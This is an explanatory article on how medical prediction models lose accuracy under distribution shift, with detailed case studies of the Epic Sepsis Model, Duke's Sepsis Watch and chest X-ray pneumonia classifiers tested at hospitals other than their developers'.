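# How much AI models lose when used in new places, on new populations and in later years

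## How a fall in performance is measured and what can cause it

Prediction models learn patterns from past examples and apply them to new ones. Hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient is developing sepsis or whether an X-ray shows pneumonia; other models classify land in satellite photographs or count heads of wheat in a field. Before releasing a model, developers test it on examples held out of its training. A model can pass that test comfortably and still do much worse at another hospital, on another group of people or a few years later. Medical researchers have long known about this problem. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) traces it back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data.

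Testing a model on examples held back from its training data is called internal validation. It can show that the model has learned more than the accidents of its training sample, but the held-back examples come from the same wards, machines and years as the training data, so it cannot show what happens when these change. Researchers test that with external validation, which uses data from a different institution, country or clinical trial, and temporal validation, which uses data from a later period than the training data. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, count temporal validation as a kind of external validation. The distinction is still useful because a model's performance can fall over time even if it is only used in one hospital. They also object to calling any model "validated", because one external test covers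 only one place and period, and a good result there guarantees little about the next hospital.

### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In medicine, the inputs (X) might be a patient's age, blood tests or scan, and the outcome (Y) might be whether the patient has a disease or dies. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three forms of shift by which part of the relation between X and Y changes.

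In covariate shift the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, while the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. A simple example is a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones. Other changes are harder to judge, because one that looks important to a clinician may not affect the model, while one that looks minor may harm it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death within two weeks, built from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital the number of orders for two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, fell, and the model became worse at identifying which patients with respiratory disease would die. When two other hospitals replaced their troponin test, used to detect heart damage, with a more sensitive version, the researchers found no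 shift. They also found that models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not work as well at academic ones.

Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while the characteristics of patients with and without the disease, P(X|Y), stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. If a model built at the specialist centres were used at the others, malignant tumours would be much rarer than in the data used to build it.

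Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. It happened with EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average risk that EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons were operating on older patients, more of whom had recently had a heart attack, perhaps because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Even so, a patient with a given set of risk factors was less likely to die than EuroSCORE predicted.

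The inputs to EuroSCORE changed along with their meaning, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that such shifts occur together more often than not. For example, new eligibility rules for a study can change the inputs, the frequency of the outcome, and the relation between inputs and outcome all at once. Concept shift also includes cases where a model has learned a shortcut, such as a scanner's mark that predicts the disease at the training hospital and nowhere else.

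### What the scores measure

Most medical models give each patient a score, often a probability. The most common summary of how good the scores are is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the paper's data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced cancer surgery.

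Acting on a model's score requires an operating threshold, above which the score counts as an alert or a positive finding. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Using a 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman who needs one, and a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19.

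Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. This is the figure that the staff who answer the alerts experience, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% might be moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease to one where 2% do.

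| Per 1,000 patients | Disease in 10% | Disease in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (60%) | 60 | 12 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 60 of 150, or 40% | 12 of 110, or about 11% |

The model separates the sick from the healthy equally well in both columns, so its AUROC is unchanged. But it raises 1.5 false alarms for every true one at the first hospital and about eight at the second.

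Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, worsens for the same reason. A model is perfectly calibrated if every risk it predicts matches the share of patients given that prediction who have the disease, so that 40% of the patients given a risk of 40% have it. Suppose the model in the table learned at the first hospital to report a 40% risk for every flagged patient. At the second hospital it would still report 40%, although 11% of the flagged patients there have the disease. Guan and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate underestimates risk at a hospital where the rate is 20%. Lasko and colleagues point out that differences in prevalence are fairly easy to correct for in simple models.

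Whether AUROC or calibration changes in a new setting depends on the kind of prediction, according to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend on the distribution of inputs among the sick and among the healthy, P(X|Y), while calibration depends on the probability of disease given the inputs, P(Y|X). A diagnostic model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack in progress from chest pain. Moving it to a new clinic mainly changes how common the cause is, so its AUROC should hold while its calibration drifts. A prognostic model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. A new clinic has a different mix of ages and cholesterol levels, so calibration should hold while AUROC changes. If neither measure changes, the most likely explanation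 is that the new clinic was not very different from the old one.

Van Amsterdam tested the idea on 1,170 published validations of heart-disease models. The variance in the relative change of AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the review had no usable data on calibration, so the calibration half of the theory went untested. Real diseases also don't follow the table above exactly, since systematic reviews have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. This is probably because clinics that see more of a disease also tend to see it at a more obvious stage. In the ovarian study, every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the other centres (0.85 to 0.93), which a change in prevalence alone could not produce.

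Van Calster and colleagues judge calibration to be more fragile than discrimination in practice. Over the decade, EuroSCORE's average predicted risk rose from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this, because the AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

### Telling shift apart from harder cases

A model may score lower at a new site partly because the new data are harder for any model, and not only because of distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets chosen because models lose accuracy on them under real-world shifts, gives the example of a model that learns to detect heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and then does worse on North American ones. Growers plant wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are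 harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, even a model trained entirely on North American photographs would score lower on them than the European model does on European ones.

The fair comparison therefore holds the test data fixed and changes only the training data. The loss due to shift is the gap between the scores of a model trained on European photographs and one trained on North American photographs when both are tested on the same North American set. As an invented example, suppose a hospital model has an AUROC of 0.85 at its original hospital and 0.75 at a new one, where a model trained on the new hospital's data reaches 0.78. The raw fall is 0.10, but shift accounts for only 0.03 of it. Lasko and colleagues note that a model's score can also rise at a new site that has more of the easy cases, which would hide any loss from shift.

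Training a local model is often impractical because it takes a great many labelled examples from the new site, and researchers who had those might not need the old model. Koh and colleagues could not run the comparison with a purely local model on any of their datasets. Where they could, they replaced part of the original training data with data from the new site and tested the resulting model there. This may understate the loss in performance caused by the shift, because the mixed model has to fit both places. For other datasets they used held-out data from the training sites. That is reasonable when the training and test sites are random draws from one large pool, as with their wildlife cameras, but less so when a dataset has only a handful of hospitals.

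For risk models, researchers can estimate the effect of case difficulty without training another model. AUROC falls when patients resemble one another, because their risks are then close together and hard to rank. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested 104 heart-disease models on patients from clinical trials, who tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the trials. Measured by the distance above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, the typical model lost about half. The researchers then calculated the AUROC each model would have had in the trial data if all its predicted risks had been exactly right. The drop from the original AUROC to that figure, roughly half of the loss, reflects the narrower range of patients, and the rest reflects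 wrong predictions. Van Calster and colleagues, who cite the same results, put the share due to the narrower range at about a third, so the split is approximate.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write a similar division as a formula. Let ℓ be the model's loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is, and let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be its average loss on patients with features x at the old and the new site. Then, with E₀ and E₁ for averages over the patients of each site:

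E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

A change in performance can be split into two terms. The first is the change that would have occurred if each type of patient had stayed as easy to predict as before and only the proportions had changed. The second is the extra error on patients of the same type. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift (2023)* also separates cases that were hard but familiar in training from cases that were rare or absent there. More training data of the right kind might help with the rare cases but may do little for the familiar hard ones. An average can hide all of these differences. In a hypothetical example from Singh and colleagues, a model's accuracy is 85% at one hospital and 83% at another, but this trivial overall difference could hide a harmful fall for one group of patients.

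Studies measure a fall in performance from at least three different starting points. The first is the performance the developer claims, which is often the only figure a hospital has. This figure can be too high for reasons unrelated to shift. Lasko and colleagues list several, including training records that contain traces of the answer, such as antibiotics that doctors had already started for the sepsis the model is supposed to predict. The developer and the new hospital may also define the disease differently. The second starting point is the model's score on held-out data from its training source, measured in the same study. Using this score removes most differences in method, but not differences in how hard the cases are. The third is the score of a model trained locally and tested on the same patients. Only this comparison isolates the effect of the shift, though a local model trained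 on few patients may set too low a standard.

The choice of comparison affects what a result shows. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on later patients. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, at a threshold of 10%, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and wrongly flag seven more of the 89 without it than expected from its 2008–2010 results. This is a fall from the model's internal score. Separating the effect of the passage of time from the effect of patients being harder to judge requires a comparison with a model trained on 2017–2019 patients, which the study also includes.

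## The Epic Sepsis Model in hospitals that did not build it

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and staff can miss them. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn staff sooner. Hundreds of hospitals that had not helped build the model adopted it, so researchers have been able to test the same software on very different patients.

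Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. A penalty during training keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in its sample. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays). Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, said in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) that the model uses 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

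Epic has since released a second version, but many hospitals have not moved to it. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### Version 1 at Michigan and elsewhere

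Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

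The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 without the model's help. That left 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

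Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals do before they start using the model. Epic also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, since staff might otherwise have missed them. That last point is reasonable, though whether finding those patients justifies almost 7,000 alerts depends on how much work each alert causes.

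The argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have raised the share of cases the model missed above 67%, and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.63. Local tuning could not have helped much either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1's weights as static, so a hospital could change the alert threshold but not how the model ranked its patients.

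In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported that the accuracy of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model varied across nine hospitals in one network. The data covered more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very sick, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

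Results from Houston are worse still, although they depend heavily on how long after an alert sepsis still counted as predicted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours, the window that Epic recommends, in 550 of those. For that window, the PPV was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%.

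Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raises the PPV to 31.4%, but in half of those cases the patient already had sepsis when the alert appeared. The median warning time was zero minutes. Part of the delay may have occurred because the alert appeared only when staff opened the patient's chart. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and Ostermayer and colleagues think this difference from Epic's training population probably contributed to the poor result. They could not test this, and Epic had also trained the model on a different definition of sepsis from theirs.

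### What version 1 had learned to predict

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things, which could account for much of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63. The fall is therefore not clear evidence that the model failed in a new place.

Epic's training labels came from billing records. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that these records are a poor guide to who had sepsis because hospitals and departments bill in different ways. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician acted on it, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left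 out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh disagreed with Epic about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but did not say that Epic had made an error in its analysis.

Another test of version 1 suggests that the choice of label matters a great deal. Dutta and colleagues cite Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Their patients were also different, so the label may not explain the whole gap in AUROC.

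An Epic spokesperson responded to this point in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), saying that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that Sepsis-3, the current international consensus definition, did not exist when Epic developed its first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016 and version 1 from 2018, so Epic must have developed the model at least two years before releasing it.

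The medication orders among the model's inputs caused a related problem, which researchers call label leakage. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis a few hours later, an evaluation counts the high score as a correct prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the model's performance changed when they counted only its earlier scores. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They gave each patient the highest score that version 1 had produced up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier. The alert threshold was again 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

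| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any order suggesting suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an alert gave staff no information. The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Blood culture orders mattered most, and the AUROC was 0.53 when only scores from before such an order were used. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one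 of the researchers, says they suspect that some of the model's input data encode clinicians' suspicions. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the record also contains fewer test results early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model.

The model, hospital and patients are the same in every row of the table, so distribution shift cannot explain any of the difference between rows. Yet AUROC falls by 0.25 from the first row to the second, more than the gap between Epic's AUROC and Michigan's. To measure how much performance was lost to shift at Michigan, researchers would have to evaluate version 1 there with Epic's labels and timing, or compare it with a model trained at Michigan. The nine-hospital results are better evidence that location matters, because a single team measured all nine.

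In 2021 Epic defended version 1 with a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that treats many poor and uninsured patients. Emergency staff saw the sepsis warning for some patients and gave the others standard care. Barey told Siwicki that septic patients in the warning group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. Doctors and pharmacists responded to the warnings together, and Barey credits the staff and the procedure as well as the software.

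The trial is good evidence that a hospital can benefit from version 1 if it organises the response well. It provides little evidence about the model's accuracy elsewhere. MetroHealth seems to have been a favourable site. Currey and Tarabichi, whose work Dutta and colleagues summarise, later found an AUROC of 0.77 for version 1 in a safety-net emergency department, well above the Michigan figure.

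### Version 2 after local fine-tuning

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it as version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis if staff suspect an infection, as shown by orders for cultures and antibiotics, and the patient's score on a standard scale of organ failure worsens by at least two points. Hospitals can also adjust version 2 using records of their own past patients, a step called local fine-tuning.

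Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: Michigan again, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Atlanta, and MetroHealth. All four had fine-tuned it before they started using it. Version 1 kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. For each site, the researchers found the threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases.

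| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

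Epic's own tests of version 2 had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the hospitals' results supported the developer's figure, with one site slightly below that range, one within it and two above it. However, the models had been fine-tuned, and Wong and colleagues (2026) could not tell how well the model would have done without fine-tuning.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2, as Epic supplied it, at Tufts Medicine, which runs three hospitals in the Boston area. Across 31,951 hospital stays, the model had an AUROC of 0.86. At the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation, its sensitivity was 62% and its PPV was 14.5%. Measured this way, even the untuned model did about as well at new hospitals as Epic had reported.

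The alert threshold varied much more between hospitals than the AUROC did. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught well under 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and using Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff many more false alarms. The scores are not probabilities, and fine-tuning did not put them on a common scale, so each hospital has to set its threshold from its own data.

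False alarms are common at every site. Even at OHSU, which had the highest PPV, about three of every four flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Alerts that warn of sepsis within the next 12 hours are even less reliable, and the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each true one. When Becker's Hospital Review asked Epic about false alarms in 2022, the company said customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

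A common adjustment is to silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and that the silence that follows can cover the hours when a warning would have been useful.

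The AUROCs in the table also leave out some patients. Version 2's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues (2026) followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital that takes longer to run blood counts gets no usable warning for more of its patients, and the AUROC does not reflect this.

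Version 2 does much better than version 1 on the problem that Kamran and colleagues identified. When Wong and colleagues (2026) counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by about 0.02 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The AUROC did not fall when they used only scores from before the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. A measure of precision rose in the lactate comparison, so that comparison may involve a different mix of patients.

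A warning before the formal start of sepsis may still come too late to change treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2's median warning came 1.9 hours before that point at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth, the two sites with the highest AUROCs. The median was 7.3 hours at Michigan and 10.3 hours at OHSU.

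### How patient mix and definitions change the AUROC

The model's AUROC at Michigan rose from 0.63 with version 1 to 0.82 with version 2, and other sites now report 0.90 or more. Only part of this improvement comes from the new model. Across four health systems, version 2 scored 0.82 to 0.92, and version 1 scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. At one of those systems, version 1 therefore did slightly better than Epic had ever reported for it, with the same weights that had scored 0.63 at Michigan.

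Version 2 can account for at most 0.17 of the 0.19 rise in AUROC at Michigan, because version 1 scored at least 0.65 at every site. Currey and Tarabichi's study allows a closer estimate because it reports both versions in one emergency department, where version 1 had an AUROC of 0.77 and version 2 had 0.90. That 0.90 is 0.27 higher than Michigan's original 0.63, but the new model accounts for only 0.13 of the difference, or about half. The rest comes from differences in the patients and in the methods.

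Even the direct comparison may favour version 2 a little. At the four systems in the 2026 study, only version 2's alerts reached the staff. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert can raise the chance that it is later counted as correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this but found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

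The patients differ mainly because the 2021 study covered people admitted to hospital, while the 2026 study also included everyone the emergency departments evaluated, many of whom went home within hours. Someone with a sprained ankle has almost no chance of developing sepsis, and nearly any model will give that person a low score. Adding many such visits to the test data raises the AUROC without any improvement in the model.

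A simple calculation, over pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model ranks the septic patient higher in 75% of pairs where the other patient was also admitted, and in 95% of pairs where the other patient went home. If 70% of the patients without sepsis went home, then

AUROC = 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.89

The same model would have an AUROC of 0.92 at a hospital that sends 85% of patients home, but 0.75 in a study of admitted patients alone.

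The 70% and 75% are close to what Dutta and colleagues found at Mass General Brigham (the 95% is invented). They ran version 2 silently for almost six months in 2024, so no alerts could influence the staff, and collected data on 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, a little above the 0.84 to 0.88 they cite from Epic's tests. It was 0.75 among the 43,247 patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for three-quarters of all sepsis cases.

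The AUROC was also lower in settings with sicker patients. For predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of risk among very sick patients, the same effect that lowered the scores of heart-disease models in clinical trials. This explanation also fits the 2026 study, where the two lowest AUROCs came from Michigan and OHSU, which supplied data only from large referral centres.

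Alerts can be just as useful when the AUROC is lower. Across all encounters at Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity gave a PPV of 11%. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold for that group gave a PPV of 19.5%. The PPV was higher because 10% of these patients developed sepsis, compared with 2.9% of all patients. However, the model flagged more than a third of the group at that threshold.

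Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge the quality of hospital care; and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which is designed for counting cases across the country. SEP-1 requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heartbeat, along with organ dysfunction. The CDC's definition requires stronger evidence of infection, including sustained antibiotic treatment.

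| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, admitted through the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The model had its best AUROC on SEP-1, although its training labels came from Sepsis-3. Its AUROC at one hospital group in one half-year ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis and the group of patients. This range is wider than the gap between Epic's figures for version 1 and the Michigan result. The 2021 Michigan study combined the CDC's criteria with diagnosis codes, while the 2026 study used Sepsis-3, which is another reason not to compare 0.63 directly with 0.82.

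Measured performance also depends on how researchers combine a patient's many scores. Most of these studies use the highest score from each stay, although staff receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 for version 2 in their Boston patients when they used the highest score. When they instead tested at each hour of the stay whether the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

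They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis leave sooner. Those patients stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The typical patient had 11 scores at MetroHealth and 93 at Michigan, so the same effect may have widened the difference between those two sites.

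Other studies of individual predictions found smaller losses. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues (2026) report 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Those models were locally trained or fine-tuned, which may have helped. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, when the easiest cases had often gone home, which probably made their test harder.

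### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, kept a high AUROC at new hospitals. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence as they arrive. Duke trained it on Duke University Hospital data from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They report no local fine-tuning.

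The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. At Duke it had been 0.882 on held-out data and 0.943 on patients from a later period, so performance did not visibly drop in Ohio. Results were similar for Black and white patients. The model performed this well even though the test data came from the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, about five years after the training data.

The test was favourable to the model in other ways. Valan and colleagues, several of whom work at Duke, used a definition of sepsis from earlier work on the model, which avoided the label mismatch that affected version 1 of Epic's model. They included everyone who stayed in an emergency department for at least an hour, except patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour. Only 3.4% of the visits involved sepsis, and the many patients who were easy to identify as not having it would have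 raised the AUROC.

A model's AUROC can be a poor guide to how useful its alerts are. Green, an emergency department with no hospital attached, had the highest AUROC of the four sites (0.960), but at a sensitivity of 60% its PPV was only 16%, compared with 20% to 24% at the other three. At a PPV of 20%, the model would have caught only 27% of Green's sepsis cases, compared with 61% to 76% at the other sites.

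The evaluation counted scores up to the start of sepsis, including those after a doctor had ordered tests or treatment, so it corresponds to the second row of Kamran and colleagues' table, where version 1 of Epic's model scored 0.62 among Michigan's inpatients. The emergency department that Currey and Tarabichi studied is a better comparison because its patients were similar, and version 1 scored 0.77 there. Patients who are easy to rule out are therefore not enough on their own to produce an AUROC above 0.9. The definition of sepsis may have helped Sepsis Watch, since it resembles SEP-1, which gave an AUROC 0.05 higher than Sepsis-3 at Mass General Brigham, but that is much less than the difference of at least 0.13 between the two models.

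## Chest X-ray classifiers at new hospitals

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Developers hope such networks can move urgent cases to the front of a radiologist's queue or clear normal images. The sepsis models took in doctors' orders, which revealed what the doctors already suspected. X-rays instead carry traces of the hospital that took them, and a network can learn to use those traces along with the appearance of the lungs.

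### One pneumonia model in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether X-ray networks work at hospitals outside their training data. They knew of no earlier test of this. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They built research models for the study by training the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the models' AUROCs for pneumonia.

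| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a model's score on data from where it was trained and its score elsewhere, and found a significant fall in three. The model trained at NIH did worse at Mount Sinai, the model trained at Mount Sinai did worse at NIH, and the model trained on data from both did worse in Indiana. The other two comparisons also used Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, too few to detect a modest fall.

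The table also allows a fairer comparison, between models tested on the same images. On Mount Sinai's images, the NIH model scored 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai model, about twice the 0.055 drop from its own score on NIH's images. On NIH's images, the Mount Sinai model scored only 0.033 lower than the NIH model, although it scored 0.085 lower than it had on Mount Sinai's images. NIH's images, or their labels, seem to have been harder for any model.

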